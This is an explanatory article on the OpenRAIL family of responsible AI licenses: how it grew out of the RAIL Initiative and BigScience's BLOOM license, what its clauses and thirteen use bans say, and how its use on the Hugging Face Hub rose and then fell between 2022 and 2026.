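# OpenRAIL and Hugging Face: the 2022 open responsible AI licenses

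## Responsible AI licenses before OpenRAIL: from the first proposals to BLOOM

OpenRAIL is a family of licenses for artificial intelligence models. An OpenRAIL license gives anyone free permission to use, change, share and sell a model, provided that they follow an attached list of prohibited uses and apply the same list to every copy and every model built from it. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, counsel at Hugging Face, announced the family on 31 August 2022. Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, an online platform where developers publish and download models. The licenses grew out of two earlier efforts, the RAIL Initiative and BigScience. The RAIL Initiative, a group of researchers and a lawyer, wrote the first "Responsible AI Licenses", or RAILs. BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, built the language model BLOOM and needed terms on which to release it.

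### What a license does

Copyright gives the author of a program control over who may copy, change and distribute it. A license is the owner's permission to do some of those things, usually on conditions. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stronger Together* that under US law the owner keeps every right unless they grant a license, so others may read code posted without one but do little else with it. A user who breaks a license's conditions may face a claim for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

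Open-source licenses come in two main kinds. A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use and lets people put their own terms on what they build. The MIT license requires only that the copyright and permission notices stay attached. A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same license. The choice between them depends on whether the developer wants improvements to be shared with the community. Neither kind restricts what the software is used for, so a hospital and an army receive the same rights.

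A license that bans a particular use is not open source under the Open Source Definition, the standard that the Open Source Initiative maintains, because the definition rules out discrimination against any field of endeavor. The best-known example is the license for JSON, a format for exchanging data, which grants the usual freedoms but adds that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argues that this clause breaks the definition, and that it is also close to useless in practice because most users can persuade themselves that they are not evil. Copyleft can also prevent use bans. Version 3 of the GPL stops anyone who passes code on from adding restrictions, so a developer who builds on that code cannot attach a use ban to the result, although Apache 2.0 allows developers to add one.

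AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. A trained model consists of code and weights, the numbers adjusted during training. BLOOM has 176 billion weights. The code may be generic and already public, while the weights hold the results of training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines or train it further for a new task, and the developer has no practical way to stop them. The standard open-source licenses were designed for code, and it is still uncertain how copyright applies to AI systems.

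### The RAIL Initiative and its argument

The founders of the RAIL Initiative worked at Google, Microsoft and IBM, among other places, and met through the Future of Computing Academy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which Brent Hecht of Northwestern University co-chaired. Danish Contractor, then at IBM Research in New Delhi, explained in VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI* that nobody can enforce ethical guidelines, and that a license might be firmer. The patent lawyer Christopher Hines drafted the first two licenses, one for end users and one for source code, after most of a year of talks with the group. Those long talks probably explain why sources differ slightly on dates. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* dates its founding to 2019, while *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff,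 Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), which several members of the initiative co-wrote, dates the proposal to 2018.

The RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License* (2019), dated 12 February, has far more specific bans than "Good, not Evil". It prohibits using the software to predict whether a person will commit a crime, to set an insurance premium, or to make realistic video of people without a caption, watermark or metadata that discloses its origin. On paper, a licensor who found a violation could disable the software through built-in instructions and demand every copy back. Hines expected several legal challenges, and Hecht expected controversy.

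Contractor and colleagues set out the full case for writing use restrictions into licenses in a paper that first circulated in 2020 and was published in 2022 by FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They start by noting that similar model architectures can recognize faces, find tumors in a mammogram or pick out people from a drone, so the eventual use may be far from anything the developer had in mind. They argue that ethical guidelines do not bind anyone, while legislation does but takes years, and the people who write it often know little about the technology. Licenses already exist, courts already hear disputes over them, and the developer who writes one knows the system's weak points.

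To show that this was feasible, they drafted sample clauses from two kinds of source. They used the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, to write bans on spreading propaganda and on imitating someone's likeness to damage their reputation. They used IBM's FactSheets, which describe what a given model was trained on and where it fails, to write bans on uses the model is bad at. For instance, a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States got a clause against forecasting anywhere else. BLOOM's license later included both kinds of ban.

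All this rested on a claim that McDuff and colleagues later stated outright: teams that cannot afford a custom legal agreement often have to release their work with no restrictions or not release it at all. That is too stark for the field as a whole. Contractor and colleagues discuss OpenAI, which at first published only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 and then offered GPT-3 through an online interface, without releasing the weights. They concede that such an interface makes enforcement easier, since the provider can cut off a user who breaks the rules. But somebody has to pay for the servers, and outsiders cannot examine the weights. The claim is strongest for a university group or a volunteer project that wants to make its model public.

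Unfortunately, those are also the licensors least able to sue. Contractor and colleagues admit that an independent developer would struggle to hold a large corporation to its terms, and that a license nobody enforces could become another form of ethics washing. They rely partly on deterrence. Corporate lawyers review software licenses before a company adopts the software, and a firm that fears litigation will probably police itself. This is plausible for a large company, but much less so for an anonymous user who has downloaded a model to harass someone.

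### How BigScience chose its license

BigScience was the kind of project the argument was about. From May 2021 to July 2022, it brought together more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, with support from the French research bodies GENCI and CNRS, to build a large language model covering 46 languages. Its participants wanted outsiders to be able to study the model, which meant publishing the weights. A group on ethical and legal scholarship prepared for the release. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the group's most visible products were an ethical charter, the license, and a week-long hackathon in which 30 legal scholars investigated the law surrounding the technology in different countries.

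BigScience first considered a non-commercial license. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat et al., 2022) explains why the project dropped it. The participants could not define a commercial application, and they found that whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than other features of the use. The second reason matters more, because a non-commercial license could have allowed a public agency to profile asylum seekers with the model while prohibiting a company from selling a harmless writing aid. BigScience therefore decided to restrict uses directly and to write its own RAIL.

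Several of the people involved worked at Hugging Face: Muñoz Ferrandis, the researchers Yacine Jernite and Margaret Mitchell, and the company's principal ethicist, Giada Pistilli, who helped describe how the charter and the license relate. Among those from outside the company, Zeerak Talat was at the Digital Democracies Institute, and Contractor, who chairs the RAIL Initiative, connected the work to the earlier licenses. The initiative says it co-developed the text.

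BigScience's *RAIL License v1.0* is dated 19 May 2022, almost two months before the project released BLOOM on 12 July. It covers the model's weights and derivatives of the model, while the source code remains under Apache 2.0. Users pay nothing and may sell what they make, provided they include the use restrictions in their agreements with the people they supply.

The BLOOM license has thirteen restrictions. Some mostly repeat duties people already have, such as obeying the law, not exploiting minors, not defaming or harassing others, and not discriminating on legally protected grounds. Others forbid impersonation, falsehoods spread to cause harm, and the release of personal information that could hurt someone. Others go well beyond ordinary legal duties and bar anyone from using BLOOM to give medical advice or interpret medical results, to make fully automated decisions that damage a person's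 legal rights, or to publish text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

Three documents contributed to this list. The first was the model card, a public description of what a model is for and where it fails. To write it, the participants had to work through foreseeable misuse, and they used that work to decide which uses to prohibit. The ban on medical advice looks like a restriction of this type, similar to the weather clause.

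Pistilli and colleagues trace the license's generous terms for redistribution to the ethical charter's value of accessibility, and its restrictions to the value of responsibility. The charter alone could not bind anyone outside the project, but the license gave it some legal force. All four writers worked at Hugging Face, which also funded the paper, so this is an insiders' account of how the charter and license were meant to work together.

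The third document was the European Union's draft AI Act, from which Jernite and colleagues say they used Articles 5 and 6 and Annex III. Article 5 listed practices the Union proposed to forbid, including social scoring. The license similarly bans uses that harm or discriminate against people because of their social behavior or predicted personality. Its ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of a particular group also follows Article 5. Article 6 and Annex III covered "high-risk" systems, including those for policing, migration and the courts. The draft Act would have let companies sell such systems if they met requirements on documentation and risk management. BigScience's license is stricter and forbids generating information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. Read literally, this ban covers a translation tool for an asylum seeker's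 lawyer as well as a system that profiles the asylum seeker.

### The feedback

Jernite opened a public thread on the Hub, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. The most substantial comment came from a researcher in linguistic steganography, which hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text so that censors don't suspect them. Recent methods use a language model to write the cover text. Labeling that text as machine-written would defeat the purpose, so the researcher warned that the labeling requirement threatened the whole field if other licenses copied it. The comment cites a November 2022 paper, so it came some months after the OpenRAIL announcement. A BigScience member thanked the researcher and promised to raise the matter with the others. By then BigScience had included the clause in the general license it based on BLOOM's, although the license for the image generator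 Stable Diffusion had left it out.

As the objection shows, any fixed list will prohibit some uses that its drafters would have welcomed. The RAIL Initiative says the user should ask the licensor for individual permission. That is not straightforward with BLOOM, because the license names "the participants of BigScience" as licensor, and in June 2022 Jernite and colleagues were already describing their thousand-strong collaboration as winding down.

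### Was BLOOM open?

After the release, people kept asking whether BLOOM was open and whether they could redistribute it and their own versions of it. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* confirms that they could redistribute both, but the text of the license had evidently not made this clear. Muñoz Ferrandis told Analytics India Magazine that an open-source license had not been possible, given what people might do with such a model. BigScience could in fact have used one but judged it irresponsible, and still wanted to call the model open. *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL, and openness of AI* (2022), from the European think tank Open Future, treated the release as a challenge to established ideas of what "open" means.

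The name did not help, because it also fit the terms of models Meta had published that year. On 3 May 2022 Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model almost exactly the size of BLOOM. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) permits only non-commercial research, allows no sublicensing, and forbids military use, surveillance and biometric processing. Researchers had to apply for access to the largest model. By late July more than 4,500 people and institutions had applied, and Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022). SEER, Meta's computer vision model, also had a research-only license. For a while, a smaller OPT model was wrongly tagged on the Hub with the permissive MIT license, and the tag had to be changed after a user pointed out the error in a forum thread, *Facebook/opt-30b license*.

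Muñoz Ferrandis called the OPT license a RAIL, and the RAIL Initiative agreed that both of Meta's licenses could count as RAILs because they restricted behavior. The term therefore covered both BLOOM, which a start-up could turn into a chatbot and sell, and OPT-175B, which a start-up could not use in any product. In August 2022 the initiative proposed using the prefix "Open" to mark the difference.

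## The August 2022 announcement and how the license works

OpenRAIL was introduced in three blog posts and a license text within two weeks. The RAIL Initiative's naming rules and the BigScience OpenRAIL-M license are both dated 18 August 2022. The license adapts BLOOM's terms so that any developer can use them for any model. Its drafters presented it in a post on 26 August, and Hugging Face announced OpenRAIL on 31 August. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the well-known OpenRAIL license for Stable Diffusion, is dated 22 August, before either post.

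### The naming rules

Under the rules, a license called a RAIL must forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions. Letters after the name show what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application or online service, M for a model and S for source code. The letters always appear in that order, so a license that restricts the use of a model and its source code is a RAIL-MS, and one that covers all four is a RAIL-DAMS.

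A licensor may add the prefix "Open" if it charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the material, and anything they build from it, on any terms that keep the use restrictions. Meta's OPT-175B license doesn't qualify because it forbids sublicensing. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* lists BLOOM's license, which meets the conditions, as the first OpenRAIL-M, though its name lacks the prefix.

"Open" therefore describes the price and the freedom to relicense. A license could forbid any number of uses and still qualify. It also doesn't have to require anyone to disclose source code, and the OpenRAIL-M text expressly excludes training data from the license. Contributors to The Turing Way, an online handbook for researchers, considered what else "open" could cover while planning a chapter with Muñoz Ferrandis that August. Their working notes, *TTW + HuggingFace/BigScience*, mention a "policy battle"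 over who defines openness, and list data, process and governance as other things that a project might open up.

### The case for OpenRAIL

Muñoz Ferrandis's announcement on Hugging Face was titled *OpenRAIL: Towards open and responsible AI licensing frameworks*. Contributors to The Turing Way copied two passages from it into *TTW + HuggingFace/BigScience*. In one, he warned that open-sourcing a model without regard to "its impact, use, and documentation" could cause concern as governments moved to regulate AI.

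In his interview with Analytics India Magazine, he argued that ordinary open-source licenses bar use restrictions and take no account of how a model differs from code. That distinction needs more support, because an operating system or a database can also serve purposes that its author would hate. The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, the chapter planned in those notes, contains a better reason, that licensors can base their bans on the limitations listed in a model card, as BigScience did. This explains the ban on medical advice but not the ban on harassment, because the worry there is that the model might do it well.

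The other option was to keep the model closed. *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) recalls that until shortly before, developers who worried about misuse had almost no alternative to this, and argues that closing access could discourage open innovation. OpenRAIL was meant to give those developers a third choice, which the drafters hoped would become standard. The RAIL Initiative wants RAILs to be for datasets and models "what open software licenses are to code".

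Open-source licenses are useful partly because developers who see "MIT" or "GPL" on a project know what it means without reading the terms. The second passage from the announcement similarly describes licenses as "a communication instrument among AI communities". Muñoz Ferrandis later predicted that the restrictions would become a community norm, so that users would know which values came with a model.

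Unlike the MIT license, which is easy to recognize because its terms barely vary, OpenRAIL lets each licensor write its own list of bans. A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar asked whether each version of the list is in effect a separate license, and whether a developer could combine two models whose lists differ. If users have to read the list each time, they can learn from the name only that some uses are banned.

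The announcement presented OpenRAIL as part of a wider set of governance tools, "not as the only solution". Pistilli told Analytics India Magazine that how well these tools work depends on how willing organizations are to follow, update and enforce them. In a joint statement to the magazine, she and Muñoz Ferrandis said that regulation complemented OpenRAIL but that the field needed something immediately rather than in three or four years.

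### What the license grants

The OpenRAIL-M text that the RAIL Initiative hosts is five pages long, with twelve clauses and a list of banned uses called Attachment A. According to the RAIL Initiative's post of 26 August, it is almost the same as BLOOM's license. The main change was adding the phrase "information and/or content" to the definitions and bans, so that they would clearly cover models that produce images as well as text.

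Clause 2 gives the user a copyright license to reproduce, sublicense and distribute the model, its derivatives and the accompanying code and documentation. The license is worldwide, perpetual, free of charge and irrevocable. Clause 3 adds a patent license, so that a contributor cannot give away a model and then sue people for using a patented technique inside it. Anyone who sues, claiming the model infringes their patent, loses this patent license. Sonar's lawyer traced the basic structure to Apache 2.0. The lawyer doubted whether anyone can patent a model, but thought it a serious problem that the RAIL for source code has no patent grant at all.

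The copyright grant is irrevocable, but it is still "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, including the bans. The patent license ends automatically when a user sues, but no clause automatically ends the copyright license when a user breaks a ban.

### The thirteen bans

Attachment A carries over BLOOM's thirteen bans, lettered (a) to (m). They differ in what a user has to do to break them.

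| What breaks the ban | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Breaking the law | Violating any applicable law or regulation (a) |
| A harmful aim | Exploiting or harming minors (b); spreading "verifiably false" content to harm others (c); manipulating vulnerable groups in ways likely to harm someone (j) |
| A harmful effect, or the potential for one | Generating personal information that someone could use to harm an individual (d); fully automated decisions that damage legal rights (h); discrimination or harm based on social behavior or personality (i); discrimination on legally protected grounds (k) |
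| How the user presents content or treats other people | Failing to disclose that content is machine-generated (e); defaming, disparaging or harassing others (f); impersonating people without their consent (g) |
| The field of use | Medical advice and interpretation of medical results (l); the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum (m) |

The bans that depend on the user's intent are easy for a well-meaning user to follow, though an outsider may struggle to prove that intent. The two bans on discrimination go further, because they cover any use that "has the effect of" discriminating. An employer that screens job applications with the model could unknowingly break the license if its results favored men.

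Some of the wording is very broad. Ban (a) includes local law, so on a literal reading, a journalist who used the model to criticize a government where doing so is illegal would also break the license. Ban (f) forbids disparaging people, which could include an unkind but accurate review of a politician's memoir. Sonar's lawyer pointed out that criminal and product liability laws on the same subjects typically run to hundreds of pages, not counting the court decisions that interpret them. A one-page version is likely to prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct.

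BigScience chose the bans in BLOOM's license with one language model in mind, but the general license based on it applied them to models BigScience had never seen. For example, a hospital that trained a model to read X-rays could not release it under the unmodified license without forbidding the model's main use. The hospital could delete the medical ban, because the RAIL Initiative lets licensors choose their own restrictions. But a user who fixes a weakness in somebody else's model still has to ask the licensor for an exception.

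### How the bans travel

Suppose Lab A releases a language model under OpenRAIL-M. Firm B downloads it, fine-tunes it on its own data and sells access through a website. Customer C uses the website to write advertisements. Company D collects text generated by B's model and trains a smaller model on it.

B's fine-tuned model is a modification of A's, which makes it a derivative under clause 1(e). B never gives anyone a copy of the weights, but it still counts as a distributor because clause 1(g) defines distribution to include offering a model as a hosted service. This is stricter than the ordinary GPL, which lets a company run modified GPL software on its own servers without sharing its changes. The GNU Affero GPL exists largely to prevent this.

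As a distributor, B has to follow clause 4. It must mark the files it has changed, keep the copyright notices and give recipients a copy of A's license. Clause 4(a) also requires B to put the bans in its agreement with customers "as an enforceable provision", and to notify them that the bans apply. B can set the other terms of the agreement itself, so it can charge a monthly fee, keep its weights secret and forbid things that A allows.

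C is then bound through its agreement with B. Clause 5 obliges B to "require all of Your users" to comply with the restrictions. C may also be bound to A directly, because clause 1(i) defines "You" to include someone who uses the model in an application such as a chatbot. Under clause 6, A claims no rights in the advertisements, but C is accountable for them and cannot use them in a way that breaks the license. For example, C has to disclose that a machine wrote them.

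The license is less clear about what B must do if C ignores these terms. In a blog post, *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) observed that clause 4(a) obliges B to make the bans enforceable but not to enforce them, and does not specify who should be able to enforce them. Clause 5 does not settle the matter, because "require" could mean that B must sue customers who misbehave or only that it must write the rule down. Mitchell would also have preferred the license to say that users "agree to" comply, since those words signal a contract to lawyers.

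Muñoz Ferrandis wrote a few months later that enforcement "is not a duty". If that is right, B can copy the bans into its terms of service and never check whether anyone follows them. Mitchell thought a stronger license could have required B to enforce its terms and report suspected violations to the developers earlier in the chain. Mitchell also wondered how far the drafters had wanted to express concern rather than pursue offenders. The license's wording gives some grounds for that suspicion, although a duty to police customers would have made the license much less attractive to a small firm.

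D's model may have a different architecture from A's and far fewer weights, but clause 1(e) also covers a model trained on another model's output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly". The clause mentions distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, and training on synthetic data. If D is one of B's customers, it has already accepted the bans and must impose them on its own users. B's terms might forbid the training altogether.

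A's case against D is weaker if D never signed up with B and copied C's advertisements from the public web. D has then accepted no agreement, and A has given up any general claim to the output, so it is hard to see what would bind D to A's definition of a derivative. If D used the advertisements to train a detector of machine-written text, the detector would probably fall outside that definition anyway, because it would not perform similarly to A's model.

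Clause 7 gives the licensor some control over the licensee after the release. The licensor reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the license, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model or modify its output. The licensee must make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Sonar's lawyer called this in some ways the license's most radical clause. He or she argued that many businesses would object more to an outsider controlling their running systems than to the ethical restrictions. The clause does not specify what happens if the licensee has added a feature that the licensor's update blocks.

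The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience intended the duty to update for critical failures that might cause unforeseen harm, but that some users worried it would make them pay for every update, even to a worse version. Some later licenses dropped the duty. The right to restrict use remotely has a more basic limit, because a licensor cannot reach a copy on a user's servers unless the user's system connects to the licensor's. The right is much more useful to a licensor that hosts the model itself.

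### Flow-down and copyleft

The drafters often compared flow-down to copyleft. According to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, copyleft is meant to stop a middleman from changing a free program and selling the result as a proprietary product, without the freedoms the author gave. BigScience had a similar worry, that people would drop its restrictions from modified versions of a model. *TTW + HuggingFace/BigScience*, a record of Muñoz Ferrandis's discussions with The Turing Way, connects the "copyleft approach" to the huge number of versions people make once a model is public. Restrictions on the original alone would soon have covered little of what people were using.

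OpenRAIL requires improved versions of a model to keep the bans, but not the freedoms. A allowed B to copy, modify and share the model, yet B can deny C all three for the improved version. C can still get the original from A, but has no right to B's improvements. The GNU Project wanted to stop middlemen like B. Under the naming rules, B's license would be a plain RAIL rather than an OpenRAIL, because B charges for access and does not let customers relicense the model.

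This was probably a sensible compromise for a license that its drafters wanted companies to adopt, since a firm can build a product on the model without giving the product away. OpenRAIL is closer to Apache 2.0 than to the GPL in what it lets a business do. But no downstream user can remove the bans, so no derivative can return to an open-source license. The RAIL Initiative warns developers about this if they are considering moving an existing project from a permissive license to OpenRAIL. Some users may stop using the project, stay on the last permissive version or start their own version from it.

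## How OpenRAIL spread on the Hugging Face Hub, 2022 to 2026

Developers on the Hub choose a license by typing one line of text, so the Hub's records show fairly well which licenses they picked, but not whether they read them.

### Tags and gates

Each model's page can have a README file, called a card, with metadata at the top that includes a searchable license tag. BOINC AI's *Licenses*, a rebranded copy of the Hub's documentation, gives the short identifiers that developers enter in this tag, such as "mit". *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists six identifiers for RAILs. Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) counted 77,022 models under them on 12 June 2025.

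| Tag | License text | Date of the text | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| openrail | None in particular | None | 37,240 |
| creativeml-openrail-m | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | 22 August 2022 | 28,613 |
| openrail++ | CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M | 24 November 2022 | 6,239 |
| bigscience-bloom-rail-1.0 | BLOOM's license | 19 May 2022 | 1,785 |
| bigscience-openrail-m | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | 18 August 2022 | 1,714 |
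| bigcode-openrail-m | BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 | By May 2023 | 1,431 |

The most common tag, "openrail", identifies the license family but not the specific license. Unless the developer also puts the full license in the repository next to the weights, users know that some uses are forbidden but not which ones. *Quick Guide to Popular AI Licenses* adds that only some licenses in the family grant patent rights, so users can't tell from the tag whether they have them. Nearly half of the models in the table have this problem, even though Muñoz Ferrandis had promoted the license as a way for AI developers to communicate.

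The order of licenses in Hugging Face's documentation may partly explain the popularity of the "openrail" tag. The tag is third in the list, after Apache 2.0 and MIT and ahead of the specific OpenRAIL licenses that have an actual text. The fairly obscure Academic Free License comes after the OpenRAIL entries, and in May 2024 2,377 models used it, compared with 1,483 for version 3 of the GPL. Some developers probably picked a license because it was near the top of the list.

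Even Stable Diffusion's metadata needed correcting. In *Update license metadata to link to actual `creativeml-openrail-m` license*, Hugging Face employee julien-c changed the license tag to the one for the model's own license.

A tag does not require the user to agree to anything. To require agreement, a developer can turn on gating, which is off by default. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then share their username and email address with the developer before they can download the files. Developers can add questions to the form, and they grant access to individuals rather than whole organizations. An older version of the instructions, copied in BOINC AI's *Gated Models*, also required users to accept the owner's terms and conditions. Gating gives the licensor a list of names and, where the form includes the license, a record that each person accepted it. But it slows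 people down, because they have to log in and request access in a browser, as Dell Enterprise Hub tells its customers.

### Hugging Face's promotion

Besides adding tags for OpenRAIL, Hugging Face promoted the licenses. Its counsel argued for them in public, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked Meta to consider relicensing its science model Galactica under OpenRAIL. Meta had released Galactica in November 2022 for non-commercial use only. Delangue made the request as clem in *OpenRail license*, a thread on the model's page.

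Hugging Face's 2023 newsletter *Ethical Openness at Hugging Face* listed promoting OpenRAIL among the company's safeguards, alongside model cards and a button for reporting harmful content. If users flagged a model as high risk, the company could ask its developer to make it private, gate it or disable access. Hugging Face has these powers because it runs the platform, regardless of a model's license.

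Sonar's lawyer counted the partnership with Hugging Face among the RAIL Initiative's strengths. The lawyer also thought the licenses had unusually good prospects because AI practitioners were asking for restrictions. In traditional open source, leaders and funders often oppose any limit on use.

Hugging Face also used the licenses in a project of its own, BigCode, a research collaboration it organized with the software company ServiceNow. BigCode built StarCoder, a language model for writing code. BigCode released its first models under an interim license, the *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, dated 22 December 2022. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a list of questions and answers about that license, says a fuller one was being drafted and was planned for release in March 2023. The final version was out by 4 May, and the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* describes it as the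 latest RAIL at that date.

### How the text changed

Each new license adapted an earlier one. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M left out the disclosure requirement but kept the ban on medical advice, although few people would ask an image generator for it. It also kept the duty to use the latest version. Stability AI removed this duty in OpenRAIL++-M, which it wrote for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. The change suited users who had trained their own models on a particular version and did not want to start again.

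BigCode added a ban on generating malware, a risk for a model that writes code. It intended its interim license for models used in coding-related tasks, but in the preamble to the final version it described the license as "generally applicable to any machine-learning Model". ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces the preamble in *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*.

The license names became hard to follow. For example, ScanCode LicenseDB lists the text of CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M as the *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*, with Hugging Face as the owner.

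Other groups wrote their own lists of restrictions. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licenses, including Meta's for Llama 2 and one for a robotics platform, and sorted them into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The researchers also interviewed four people who had released projects under such licenses. A roboticist had needed terms about physical destruction, which were irrelevant to language models. Another developer said licensing was "not our expertise". A third had avoided modifying an existing open-source license because others would struggle to tell the two versions apart.

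In March 2024, the RAIL Initiative responded with an online license generator that had ten compulsory bans and fifteen optional ones. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, found that people had used it to make 308 licenses in fourteen months, excluding obvious tests. The most popular type allowed research use only, so many of the people who made a RAIL did not want an open one.

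### Counting the models

Paul Keller and Nicolò Bonato made an early count, which Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) summarizes. McDuff and colleagues extended that count to January 2024, using a Hub service that lists each model's license, creation date and downloads. They counted again in 2025. The percentages below cover only models with a license tag.

| Date | Count by | Licensed models | Models under RAILs | Share |
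|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Open Future | Not given | Not given | 0.5% |
| September 2022 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | Not given | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | Open Future | About 39,000 | About 2,700 (implied) | 7% |
| January 2023 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | About 40,000 (implied) | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | 174,163 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Almost 650,000 | About 78,000 (implied) | 12.1% |

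The two figures for January 2023 cover about the same number of licensed models, so the gap must come from the number of models under RAILs, which differs by some 1,300. At the average pace of 2023, developers added that many in less than two weeks, so the two teams may just have counted on different days. McDuff and colleagues also seem to have calculated the earlier totals from creation dates. If so, a model uploaded in January but tagged in March would count toward January.

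From January 2024 to 2025, the number of models under RAILs nearly doubled, but their share of licensed models halved because the total number of licensed models almost quadrupled. Their share of newly added licensed models fell more sharply, from about 28% during 2023 to about 8% between January 2024 and the 2025 count.

The halving is probably real and not a result of changed definitions. The 2025 paper defines a RAIL as any license with use restrictions, but its 12.1% appears to exclude Llama and Gemma, the language models of Meta and Google, which have their own licenses. The share works out at about 78,000 models, close to the 77,022 that the Critical Science Reading Group found under the six RAIL tags alone at around the same time. The 2024 paper had also counted Llama 2 separately, with 3,566 models.

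Even at 24%, these counts overstated how widely OpenRAIL was used. McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons. Creative Commons licenses covered less than a third as many models as RAILs did, so the typical model under a RAIL must have had few users.

Stable Diffusion probably explains much of this. Text-to-image models were the most common type under these licenses, and hobbyists can fine-tune Stable Diffusion to draw a particular character or style and upload the result. Because of flow-down, each of these versions is supposed to carry the same bans. The makers of one popular model could therefore add thousands of tags by choosing the license, whether or not the developers who fine-tuned it liked that license.

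Growth slowed unevenly across the OpenRAIL tags. *Quick Guide to Popular AI Licenses* took its figures from the Hub in May 2024. By June 2025, the number of models tagged "openrail" had increased by a third, and the number under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M by about half. OpenRAIL++-M grew faster, from 2,379 models to 6,239, but Apache 2.0 nearly tripled, from 97,421 to 288,171.

In May 2026, RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) scanned about 2.9 million models. Almost 70% had no license, and more than two-thirds of the rest had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. Among licensed models, OpenRAIL was the third most popular license family, after Apache and MIT. It had been second in January 2024, before MIT overtook it. The ranking doesn't show whether OpenRAIL's share kept falling after 2025.

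### Why the share fell

Open-source licenses gained only part of the share that OpenRAIL lost. Apache, MIT and the GPL covered about 57% of licensed models in January 2024, according to figures in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, a later version of the 2024 paper. In 2025 those three and the BSD licenses covered 61.5%. RAILs lost twelve points over the same period, so more than half of the loss went to other kinds of licenses.

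Some of these were written by large companies that wanted use restrictions but not OpenRAIL's terms. Meta's Llama licenses require any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. A license with that condition is still a RAIL, but not an OpenRAIL. Google also wrote its own terms for Gemma. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which used both model families, notes that Gemma 2's code was under Apache 2.0 while its weights came with a separate policy on prohibited uses. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models had to follow the company's terms, and people were now fine-tuning language models in very large numbers.

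The RAIL Initiative had wanted developers to share a standard, but the biggest developers each wrote their own licenses. Use restrictions could therefore spread while OpenRAIL declined. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licenses with acceptable-use policies were replacing unrestricted ones when measured by downloads.

OpenRAIL also lost its most important user, Stability AI. The company released SDXL, its main image model of 2023, under OpenRAIL++-M. For Stable Diffusion 3, in 2024, it switched to its own license, which requires businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to get a separate agreement. The change was about money, since OpenRAIL lets companies of any size use a model for free.

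Other developers gave up use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek had included them in its licenses for V2 and V3, but in January 2025 it released its reasoning model R1 under MIT. Google later made a similar change with Gemma 4, which is under Apache 2.0 according to *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026). Competition is a likely reason. Alibaba's Qwen and France's Mistral had already released prominent models under Apache 2.0, and a company choosing between two similar models has little reason to pick the one with use restrictions for its lawyers to review.

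Hugging Face made the same choice for SmolLM3, a language model it built and released in 2025. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) lists SmolLM3 under Apache 2.0 and BLOOM under its original RAIL. The choice is rather telling because Hugging Face had urged Meta to adopt OpenRAIL. The company may have seen less risk in SmolLM3 because it is small, but BigScience's license had no exemption for small models, and anyone can use one to harass people.

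People who build on others' models also switch licenses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the license tags of models on the Hub with those of the models they came from, then ranked the common licenses so that most changes moved down the list. OpenRAIL++-M and CreativeML OpenRAIL-M are near the top, with Gemma's and some of Llama's terms. MIT and Apache 2.0 are further down, and the generic "openrail" tag is lower still. A developer who replaces CreativeML's tag with "openrail" may intend to keep its use restrictions, but the new tag doesn't identify them. Switching to MIT removes the restrictions from the label even if the original license requires them.

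By August 2026, a clear minority of the leading models had use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the top 500 and found that 61.4% had permissive licenses. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with use policies, a group that combines RAILs with Llama's and DeepSeek's terms. Gemma's separate policy covered 3.4%.

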